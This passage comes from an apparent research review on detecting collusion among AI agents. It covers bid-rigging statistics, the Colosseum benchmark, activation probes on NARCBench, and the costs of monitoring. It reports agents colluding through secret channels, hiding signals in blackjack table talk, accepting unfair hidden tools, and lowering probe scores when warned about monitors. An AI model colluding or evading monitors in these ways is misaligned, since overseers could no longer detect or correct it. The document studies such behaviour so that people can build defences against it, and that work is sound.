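A coalition that hides its messages perfectly still has to act on them. B and D cannot get the weaker applicant hired without voting for that applicant, so an overseer who never sees their private channel can look for signs of the pact in their votes. Watching actions may also help detect tacit collusion. But honest agents often act alike too, especially when they are copies of one model.

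### How economists look for bid rigging

Economists face the same problem with firms that bid for public contracts. The lowest sealed bid wins, so colluding firms can agree on a winner in advance and have the others submit deliberately high "phantom" bids to make the auction look competitive. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out what bids should look like when firms don't collude.

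Honest bids should be independent once the economist has allowed for costs that everyone can see, such as a firm's distance from the site. If all the firms bid high on a remote road, the cost of getting there explains it. If one firm bids higher than expected from its costs whenever another bids lower, they may be taking turns to win. Honest bids should also be exchangeable, which means that a firm responds to its rivals' costs and not to who they are. A firm that bids less aggressively against one rival than against others with similar costs may have an arrangement with that rival.

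Bajari and Ye tested both predictions on contracts for seal coating, a cheap way to make a road surface last longer, in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. In the 1980s, the owner of the market's largest firm had been sentenced to prison for rigging bids, and two other owners had paid fines. Of 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about one failure per test.

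One of those failures is very hard to explain by chance. Firms 2 and 4 had bid against each other 67 times, and the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of −0.52, which would happen by chance only about three times in a million. The exchangeability failure, by firms 2 and 5, is much weaker evidence, because among 23 honest pairs at least one would look that suspicious about 9% of the time.

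Even so, Bajari and Ye did not conclude that anyone was colluding. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic, and collusion would have implied margins far higher than the veterans believed. Taking those beliefs into account, honest competition came out as by far the most probable explanation. (The veterans themselves ran firms in the industry, so some readers may find this less reassuring than others.)

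The first analysis had produced many more failures. When the researchers described the pattern to contractors, the contractors pointed out that the analysis had ignored how well each firm knew each state's rules. An overseer who overlooks something that honest agents all respond to will likewise mistake honest behavior for collusion.

The tests also need something observable about the firms' costs to vary. Bajari and Ye prove that otherwise, honest bidding and a cartel of some of the firms can explain the same bids equally well. Even with that variation, a cartel could pass every test, for example by having all the firms bid 10% above their honest bids, which would keep the bids independent and exchangeable. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately done this, but agents that have each learned to keep prices high, like the pricing programs described earlier, might do something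 similar without intending to.

Another suspicious pattern is a shortage of losing bids just above the winning one, which *Missing Bids* documents in Japanese procurement auctions. A winner with no close rival could have charged more and still won, so an honest firm should have learned to do so. Regulators generally treat such patterns as a reason to look closer. For example, Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators who routinely screen for companies that withhold capacity at the same time, then investigate further if the evidence is strong enough.

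The independence test works poorly for the hiring committee because its members talk to each other, so even honest votes will depend on what others said. Testing for exchangeability works better, since an honest D should find a doubt about the applicant's references as persuasive from A as from B. An overseer could replay the discussion with the names swapped. If only B can ever persuade D, that needs explaining, though the reason may be innocent. For example, B may be the only member who was asked to check references.

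### Measuring the damage with Colosseum

Economists have to estimate what honest firms would have bid. Nakamura and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty in Colosseum by giving agents tasks in which a computer can score every outcome. In one task, each agent claims a ticket from a software team's to-do list. The group earns points for each ticket, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when agents claim tickets that suit them badly or when more than one agent claims the same ticket. In a second task, agents schedule meetings, and in a third, they schedule hospital patients and move supplies.

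In symbols, their condition for a coalition *S* to collude to degree Δ is

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*_S, *x*_rest) ≥ Δ

Here *F* is the group's score, *x*\* is what the agents choose when the group works as intended, *x*_S is what the coalition chose, and *x*_rest is a fixed baseline for everyone else, such as what they would do without collusion. Taken literally, the formula misses a coalition that works by persuading others. B and D have only two of the five votes, so with the other three held at their honest values, the formula shows no damage from the pact.

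The regret measures in Colosseum avoid this because they use the choices that the agents actually made. An agent's regret is the number of points it missed by not taking its best option, given what the others did. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose coalition members B and D have regrets of 0 and 1, while A, C and E have 2, 3 and 4. The average is 3 outside the coalition and 0.5 inside it, so the coalition advantage is 2.5.

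An honest pair could get the same advantage by luck, so that advantage is weak evidence of collusion without a comparison. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on the same problems with and without a secret channel between two randomly chosen agents. Nothing in the instructions suggested collusion. In another version, they told the two agents to maximise their joint score. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

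| Change from having no secret channel | Secret channel only | Secret channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of an effect. If the channel did nothing and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. The average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The average collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Giving honest agents a secret channel therefore reliably changed how they talked, but there is no clear evidence that it changed what they did.

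GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, the channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for extra runs because it stood out in the first 10, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 were told to favour their partner but gained little from it. They gained little even when they chose first, so they were failing to take better tickets that were available. Agents told to deceive and manipulate the others also gained less advantage than agents told just to maximise their joint score.

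Across the 19 models, how collusive the messages looked was not reliably linked to how much the pair gained. A monitor that reads only messages will therefore flag some plans that produce no gain.

Collusion can also succeed without noticeably worsening the group's result. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled the supplies. When these coalitions tried to benefit themselves, the group's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest groups. It rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 only when the colluders tried to do damage even at their own expense. An overseer who tracked only the group's performance would have missed the self-serving coalitions, although comparing their members' results with everyone else's usually showed that the members had come out ahead.

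Colosseum is much better suited to research than to everyday monitoring. It needs an exact score for every outcome, but nobody can calculate what each applicant would have been worth to the company. It also requires the overseer to know who is in the coalition. Checking every possible group instead would bring back the false alarms described earlier.

### Agents that use tools

In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a detector for agents that different companies run on a shared platform, such as suppliers' agents bidding for contracts. No company can look inside another's models, so the detector relies on messages, tool calls and timing. It estimates over many runs how much an agent's output reveals about who will win. It also shuffles the agents' identities to test whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes stands out from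 the shuffled ones, and it checks for unusual wording, timing and sequences of tool calls. It combines these results into one score and sets the threshold using runs without collusion.

Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the paper's result tables contain placeholder figures instead of measurements. One of its assumptions also looks doubtful. Ghanem expects an honest agent's output to reveal almost nothing about who wins, but an honest supplier with low costs will bid low and win because of it.

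The paper also derives a limit that is simpler than Cachin's. If *α* is the false-alarm rate and *ε* is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, measured in natural units, then

recall ≤ *α* + √(*ε*/2)

When *ε* is 0.005 and the false alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of collusion. Colluding suppliers may need to share only one to three bits per round, enough to say whose turn it is to win, so their messages could easily keep within that value of *ε*. But *ε* covers everything the monitor sees, including outcomes, so a coalition that changes who wins often enough to matter will tend to be easier to detect.

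### Agreement without contact

If two copies of a model each independently pick option A 90% of the time and option B otherwise, both pick A in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both pick B in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree 82% of the time without any contact.

Even 82% is too low a baseline when the copies see the same case, because whatever leads one of them to pick B will often lead the other to pick B too. If the two agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, they agree with probability 0.82 + 0.18*ρ*:

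| Correlation between their choices | Agreement with no contact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.26 | 87% |
| 0.36 | 88% |
| 1 | 100% |

The two middle correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which used classifiers on models' internal states to judge whether claims were true. The errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Agents' choices in a real task could be more or less correlated than these errors.

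This difference of a few percentage points can cause many false alarms. An overseer who assumed that honest pairs agree 82% of the time and allowed a 1% false alarm rate would flag any pair that agreed on at least 177 of 200 decisions. An honest pair with a correlation of 0.36 would be flagged more than half the time.

Researchers have deliberately produced agreement among agents that had no contact. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) trained twelve agents separately, in three groups, with every agent in a group learning the same fixed rule. Agents in the same group then agreed 98.4% of the time, although they had never exchanged a message or affected each other's rewards.

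*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured how much two simulated predators' moves depended on each other, to detect coordination through moves. But the measure rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation, even if neither responded to the other.

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed the same teammate in the card game Hanabi, and all three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. This is partly because some cases are harder than others. After adjusting for difficulty and accuracy, the excess disappeared for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were still wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected. An overseer who saw three agents make the same unlikely mistake could easily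 suspect collusion.

Real collusion can be just as hard to see in this kind of data. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the logs of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict, by comparing the real logs with 2,000 versions with the agents' names shuffled.

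The first analysis wrongly found strong evidence of coordination (*p* = 0.0005) because the program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before running the test. All 2,286,667 pairs in the real data therefore came from different agents, which no shuffled version could match. The number of pairs was identical to the number of "coordinated" pairs, which revealed the error.

After Murtuza fixed this, 88.55% of the pairs came from different agents, significantly less than in the shuffled versions. Agents mostly returned to pages they were already editing. Yet they were certainly coordinating, because their posts contain the answers they passed to each other. Murtuza found the vocabulary of such exchanges in 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total. The faulty test had correctly indicated coordination, but for a bad reason, and the corrected test measured a pattern that had little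 to do with how the agents cooperated.

### Setting an honest baseline

The most direct way to learn how often honest agents agree is to run honest agents on the same cases. Suppose copies of B and D agree on 88% of applicants when they work alone and on 93% after an honest discussion. If the real B and D agree on 97%, honest discussion leaves only four percentage points unexplained. If the overseer compared them only with copies working alone, it would count ordinary persuasion as collusion.

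A control group has to match the suspected colluders in everything except the collusion, which is difficult. Nakamura and colleagues kept the task and instructions the same, but their secret channel also let two agents communicate more. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A group with an extra channel that everyone can read would help. Mohsin and Rahman deal with differences in instructions by giving agents the same prompt and letting each one choose whether to collude.

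In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a private channel or secret strategy hints in competitive games, and told them that using these tools would be unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz then offered similar help that was openly available to every player. Qwen always accepted it, which suggests it had objected to the unfairness. Claude refused this help too, so its earlier refusals are much weaker evidence of its attitude to collusion.

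The wording of the offer and of the agents' instructions also mattered. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the secret tools neutrally, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints 100% of the time when instructed to maximise its survival and points, but 14% of the time without that instruction. An overseer should therefore measure the honest baseline under several sets of instructions.

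Varying the task can also produce evidence, for the reason Bajari and Ye give. If the company swaps the two applicants' qualifications, honest agents should switch to whoever is now stronger, while agents that have agreed on a name will stick with it. This works only if the agents cannot renegotiate, and the company can do it only on test cases, since it can't hire people based on invented files.

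Mixing models from different developers is a tempting alternative, because a team without copies should have fewer habits in common. Unfortunately, the gain seems to be small. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for how often two models accept the same false claim shows why:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates. Mixing families lowers *ρ* but does not itself change the first term, and it may raise the error rates if the replacement is a worse model. In one set of tests, pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and mixed pairs did so 8.9% of the time. With a different type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

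*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports this. On the HELM collection of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. An overseer who replaces D with another company's model should still expect it to agree with B often without colluding.

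## Detecting collusion from models' internal states

Honest copies of a model can write the same messages and cast the same votes as B and D. An overseer that can record each model's internal states may still be able to tell B and D from the honest copies, because only B and D are acting on a private agreement. Activation probes are meant to detect that difference.

### Turning activations into a score

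As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 64 layers, has 5,120 activations per token in each layer. Activations depend on everything the model has processed so far, including its instructions and any private messages.

Rose and colleagues train their probe on committee discussions in which two of the four agents have secret instructions to collude. They record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, in five of the middle layers, and label the agent as a colluder or honest. After putting the numbers on a common scale, they fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number so that the weighted total separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's suspicion score is that total:

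*s* = *z* · *d*

Here *z* is the agent's list of activations and *d* is the list of weights. Suppose there were three activations instead of 5,120 and the weights were 0.8, 0.6 and 0. If B's activations are 2, 1 and −1, its score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If A's are 0.5, −0.5 and 2, its score is 0.1. The third activation differs a lot between A and B, but its weight is 0 because it did not help to identify colluders in training.

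A probe that uses so many numbers can easily look better than it is. Rose and colleagues kept 36 collusive committee discussions, which gives 72 colluders and 72 honest agents. With 144 examples and 5,120 numbers for each, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researchers therefore test each probe on subject areas left out of its training.

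### Combining several agents' scores

The overseer needs one verdict for the whole group. Suppose the hiring committee has only four members, and they score 2.2 (B), 1.8 (D), 0.1 (A) and −0.1 (C). Rose and colleagues propose five ways to combine such results:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score, here 2.2 |
| Deception Split | The average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two, here 2.0 |
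| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier trained on the split and on the scores' average, range and variance |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier trained on all the agents' activations, arranged from the most to the least suspicious agent |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations, ignoring the suspicion scores |

Each method has a weakness. A lone deceiver can set off Peak Suspicion, and Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. Activation Alignment treats low similarity as suspicious, but on some tasks the colluding groups were more similar than the honest ones.

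Rose and colleagues call their general framework of sensors and statistical tests, described earlier, HELIOS.

### How well the probes did on NARCBench

To test the probes, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three sets of tasks. The Core set has 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients receives a liver, and the colluders have instructions to favour the patient preferred by the hospital's largest financial donor. The Transfer set has 36 collusive and 36 honest runs across six other kinds of work, such as reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news story.

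The Stego set has 20 blackjack games, each played once with colluders and once without. One colluder counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to signal when its partner should bet more. The pair invent a new code before each game. Aaron Rose, the undergraduate who led the project, took the idea from the film *21*, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

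The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four openly available models, using only the committee tasks, and then applied it to the other two sets without retraining. On committees from unfamiliar fields, every model's best method had an AUROC of 1.00. The other results were more uneven:

| Model | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, average of five | Transfer, best method | Transfer, average of five |
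|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The blackjack result of 0.99 to 1.00 comes from choosing the best of five methods for each model after seeing their scores. An overseer would have to choose in advance, and scores vary widely by method and task. With GPT-OSS on blackjack, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. But with Qwen on the Transfer tasks, Activation Alignment scored only 0.48.

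Detection was also much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. With Llama, the model that gave the best results, the best method caught only 38% of collusion on the Transfer tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Activation Alignment caught all the collusion in the blackjack games at that rate, but there were only 20 honest games, so a 1% rate means there were no false alarms. That would not be very surprising even if the true rate were above 10%.

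Collusion in the Transfer tasks was even harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues used eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to 0.51, but the blackjack results stayed close to perfect.

### Probes against transcript readers

Rose and colleagues also asked AI models to read the table talk and decide whether each game was suspicious. The results depended heavily on the model and on what it knew about the threat:

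| Reader | What it had to go on | Collusive games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | A request to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A request to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
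| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 made no mistakes when given a description and examples of card counting, so the table talk contained enough evidence to catch the colluders. Carissa Cullen, who now co-leads the project, told Oxford Engineering that the model "did not produce useful results" because it marked every run as collusion, but that is true only of the version with the vaguest instructions.

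Rose and colleagues reply that an overseer will rarely know exactly what kind of collusion to expect. They consider it fairer to give the reader, Sonnet 5, examples from the committees, because the probes were trained on those. With these examples, Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

This reply seems reasonable, but the comparison still gives the probes two advantages. A reader has to give a verdict on each game, whereas an AUROC of 1.00 only means that some threshold would have separated the games perfectly, and the overseer would still have to find it. The probes were also indirectly exposed to the colluders' secret instructions, which the readers never saw, because those instructions were part of the text that produced the activations.

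### What did the probe learn?

If the probe has learned to recognise collusion itself, it should also work when nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested this on the experiment described earlier, in which two agents approve each other's work that they cannot properly check. The three methods that use only suspicion scores did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. Activation Alignment scored 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73.

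Agents stated that they were coordinating in only 2 of these 229 rounds, and many of the rest may have involved poor judgement rather than collusion. The low scores may therefore reflect mislabelled rounds as much as a weak probe.

The researchers also built a small imitation of the OpenAI message board, where agents could answer another agent's request for help. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The five methods scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but these scores mean very little with so few examples. In addition, the probe came from Qwen while the agents ran on GPT-OSS, and there is no reason to expect the hundredth number in one model's internal state to mean the same as the hundredth in the other's.

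The probe may have done well on NARCBench simply by detecting which agents had secret instructions. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the names, wording and subjects, gave some honest agents an aggressive manner, and made the final request identical for every agent. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it performed close to chance.

These precautions rule out some shortcuts, but the probe may still be detecting secret instructions rather than collusion, which is the most important one. The test with random halves could not check for this because no agent in either half had secret instructions. Success on new tasks doesn't rule this out either, because the colluders in those tasks also had secret instructions.

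The blackjack results have a similar problem. All four players have much the same instructions in an honest game, but two of them have very different instructions from the others in a collusive one. That difference could make the players' activations less similar even if the colluders never exchanged a signal, which may be why Activation Alignment did so well.

Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than this. An early version of Rose and colleagues' paper reported, as a preliminary finding, that the receiving agent's activations spiked at the words that carried the signal. The agent needs its instructions to know which words matter, but instructions that stay the same throughout a game would not by themselves explain a spike at particular words.

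### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

Mohsin and Rahman tested the simpler explanation by adding agents that received the colluders' instructions and refused to follow them. When they trained Rose and colleagues' probe on their own committee data, its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers was 0.46, about chance. The probe had learned to detect whether an agent had the instructions, but not whether it had accepted them.

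Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had an honest reason to coordinate in private, but only 19% of ordinary honest agents. Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild the detector because its code is not public, so the original might behave somewhat differently.

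Colluders are surprisingly easy to distinguish from ordinary honest agents. A classifier given only the number and length of an agent's messages, its speaking position and the size of the committee did so with an AUROC of 0.88. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.54 when distinguishing colluders from refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, using refusers and other near misses as honest examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

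The AUROC fell less in the other three tests. Without the instructions, it was 0.75 on a second task, in which agents decide whether to approve a change to a computer program, and 0.77 and 0.80 for two other models on the committee task. The instructions seem to account for most of the probe's success, but the 0.61 is the lowest of the four results.

Unfamiliar input may explain part of these drops, so another test leaves the text unchanged. In some episodes, the agents instructed to collude made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the agents acted on the instructions. A version of the probe that ran during the discussion usually raised its alarm in the same round that the instructions arrived.

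The refusers are not a perfect comparison either, because they did not choose to refuse. An extra sentence in their instructions said that they had decided not to take part. The better probe flagged only 5% of their episodes, but the rate may be this low because the probe detected that sentence.

If somebody secretly told B to favour the weaker applicant and B refused, an alarm would still be useful, because the company would want to know about the message. Such a probe could help when an attacker has hacked an agent or slipped text into its input, since the overseer may never see the instruction. But the alarm wouldn't prove that B had done anything, and the probe may miss a pact that B and D came up with themselves.

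Rose and colleagues have not directly answered these findings. The latest version of their paper does not cite Mohsin and Rahman or use refusers as a comparison. They do acknowledge that differences between the agents' instructions could contribute to the results, and that they cannot directly verify their assumption that these differences do not. The new experiments on uninstructed collusion address the same concern, with mixed results.

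They may already have some useful data. Of their 50 committee runs with instructions to collude, they discarded 14 because the colluders did not both vote for the target or showed no sign of coordinating. They also discarded four Transfer runs in which agents running on Qwen refused. Discarding these runs made the labels cleaner, but runs in which agents received the instructions and did not follow them are the ones needed to find out what the probe detects.

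### When the vote gives the answer away

A monitor can also look better than it is if it judges an episode after the result is known. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, collusion counts as successful when every colluder votes for the target. A rule that flags any committee where anyone voted for the target therefore had an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations or reading the discussion, but it caught nothing when applied before the vote.

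AI models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman recommend testing monitors before the vote and on every attempt, including failed ones. Such tests are also closer to what the hiring company needs, since it would rather stop B and D before they choose the applicant.

It is unclear how far this problem affects NARCBench. Mohsin and Rahman say that its committee tasks are scored after the vote. Rose and colleagues say in one appendix that the activations come from the three rounds of discussion before the vote, and in another that they come from the final recommendation. If the second description is right, the votes may have contributed to the perfect scores on the committee tasks. The blackjack games have no vote, so their results do not depend on which description is right.

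### How much the discussion reveals

Probes usually beat transcript readers by a wide margin in these experiments. Mohsin and Rahman argue that the public discussion often contains very little evidence for even a good reader to find. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

To measure this, Mohsin and Rahman had an AI model label which option each message supported. Three people checked 60 of the messages, and their majority verdict agreed with the model on 97%. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 5% of attempts, while the better probe caught 86%. Among attempts that nobody had argued for in public, the classifier caught none and the probe caught 77%.

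Mohsin and Rahman's own results contradict their claim that this is a ceiling on what any reader of the discussion could achieve. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier that counted words caught 20% of attempts, and an AI model that read the discussion caught 25%. Tone and word choice evidently provide some information that the agents' positions do not, and a better reader might find more of it.

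Still, even 25% is far below 86%. The earlier results suggest that this is because the probe has indirect access to the secret instructions, which are not in the discussion. Its lead over the transcript readers is therefore weak evidence that it is better at recognising collusive behaviour.

The attempts with no public argument also did less harm, because roughly six in seven of them failed. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts. A company that cares mainly about preventing bad hires can therefore expect more from a transcript reader than the 57% figure suggests, though it would still want to know about failed attempts.

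### Agents that choose to collude

A probe cannot use the instructions to tell colluding agents from refusing ones if both received the same instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore ran 900 episodes in which agents received the instructions to collude, plus a sentence saying the decision was theirs. By a loose count, 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused.

A probe trained on these choices separated clear joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. Mohsin and Rahman then applied it to the original colluders and refusers, with the instructions and private messages removed. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the probe trained on instructed collusion. This is reasonably good evidence that the activations contain some information about an agent's decision, although the agents' own wording could account for part of the score.

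The probe is not yet accurate enough to be a useful alarm. It initially caught 19% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding more kinds of honest behaviour to its training data raised this to 45%, with an AUROC of 0.91. Most of its worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed to do something honest, so it seems to detect agreement more than dishonesty.

More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help much. Raising the number of clear joiners in training from 160 to 674 increased recall only from 10% to 14%. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model they used may limit the signal's strength. Larger models' decisions might be easier to detect, but nobody has shown this yet.

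Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the model uses what the probe detects. They took the direction that the instruction-trained probe relies on and erased it from colluders' activations. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction made no real difference. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The researchers take this to mean that the direction represents having a goal that the agent has not rejected, but not the decision to act on it. Their results fit this reading, though they did not test it directly.

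### Goals trained into the model

Training can also give an agent a hidden goal, without secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of their model to imitate colluders' replies and another to imitate honest agents' replies, without showing either any instructions to collude. In a pilot test, agents running on the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents running on the second copy or the original model never did.

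The instruction-trained probe separated the colluding agents from those running on the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995. It still scored 0.991 when limited to messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The prompts never mentioned collusion, so the probe cannot have succeeded by recognising an instruction, which makes it considerably more interesting than it seemed from the experiment with refusers alone.

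The probe worked less well as an alarm. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it flagged every group with a trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups running on the honest copy and 28% of those running on the original model. All the scores had shifted upwards, which does not affect AUROC. An overseer could correct for the shift by setting a new threshold on honest episodes. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

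Writing style is another possible explanation for the 0.995. The first copy learned from text that colluders had written, and may have picked up their style along with their goal. A classifier that counted words in the public messages scored 0.81, so the two copies did write differently. The experiment also covered only ten scenarios, and its colluders voted for the target quite openly.

A goal that an agent learns by imitating colluders may also look different internally from one it develops through long trial and error. Mohsin and Rahman cite a study by Haralambiev in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade probes. OpenAI's agents learned to communicate through reinforcement learning, and neither NARCBench nor this experiment shows whether a probe would have caught them.

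### Agents that know about the probe

In the experiments described so far, the agents had no reason to think that anyone was recording their activations. In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring their activations. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the probe then detected fewer of them at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC hardly changed.

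A warning can reduce the share of colluders caught without changing the AUROC if it lowers every agent's score by the same amount. Suppose honest agents average 0 and colluders average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest agents and 75% of colluders. If the warning lowers all the scores by 1, the same threshold flags only 37% of colluders. The AUROC does not change because the two groups are still as far apart as before, and lowering the threshold to 1.33 would restore the original result.

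Mohsin and Rahman found much the same. Their probe's recall fell from 87% to 71% when they told agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms fell almost to zero, and a new threshold recovered much of the lost recall. This suggests that the colluders had little specific control over what the probe detects.

In a milder version, Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents still colluded. Averaged over the tasks the probe wasn't trained on, Deception Split fell from 0.89 to 0.82 and Peak Suspicion from 0.86 to 0.83, while Activation Alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.66.

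An overseer could allow for such shifts by setting the threshold using scores from honest agents given the same warning. That would not help against agents that have learned to keep their scores low only when they collude. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman trained agents to do this, so their results show only how well probes work on agents that try to evade them when asked. Developers who penalise agents for high probe scores could teach them to evade the probe, much as penalising chains of thought taught models to hide their cheating.

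## What monitoring costs

Checking alarms is likely to be the biggest cost of monitoring for collusion, because collusion is probably rare and even a good monitor will flag many honest agents. The cost of computation is easier to measure and seems affordable, at least for a large developer. Monitoring also requires access to models' internal states, slows the agents down, and sometimes makes their work worse. When something goes wrong, the overseer also has to pay for an investigation.

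### Computation

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out the company's new safeguards in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the safeguards include a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to the newsletter thezvi.

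If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that agents use, a company with a fixed supply has about 83% of it left for the agents' own work. The monitoring system covers only OpenAI's riskiest work, so the increase across the whole company is smaller. If that work used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 5% overall.

OpenAI's system looks for misaligned behaviour in general. A developer that already runs such a system can look for collusion in the same transcripts, but the extra cost depends on how much the monitor has to read at once.

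Reading each message once takes fairly little compute. In the hiring committee, each of the five agents already reads the whole discussion, so a monitor running on the same model is in effect a sixth reader, and it writes very little.

The cost grows much faster if the monitor rereads the whole discussion each time a message arrives. It would read 210 messages in total for the committee's 20, and about 2.5 billion for the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's internal board. A developer can avoid most of this by storing the monitor's earlier calculations or having it keep a summary, although a summary may leave out the detail that connects two agents.

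A monitor can detect some collusion only by comparing agents. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked one model instance at a time missed attacks divided among several, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board form about 719,400 pairs, and there are far too many larger coalitions to check one by one.

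### What OpenAI covers

A monitor with low overhead is of little use if it misses most of the work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier monitoring system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents, and that the traffic it missed came mainly from custom or local setups. But the internal message boards appeared elsewhere, in training and testing runs, which OpenAI monitored less closely.

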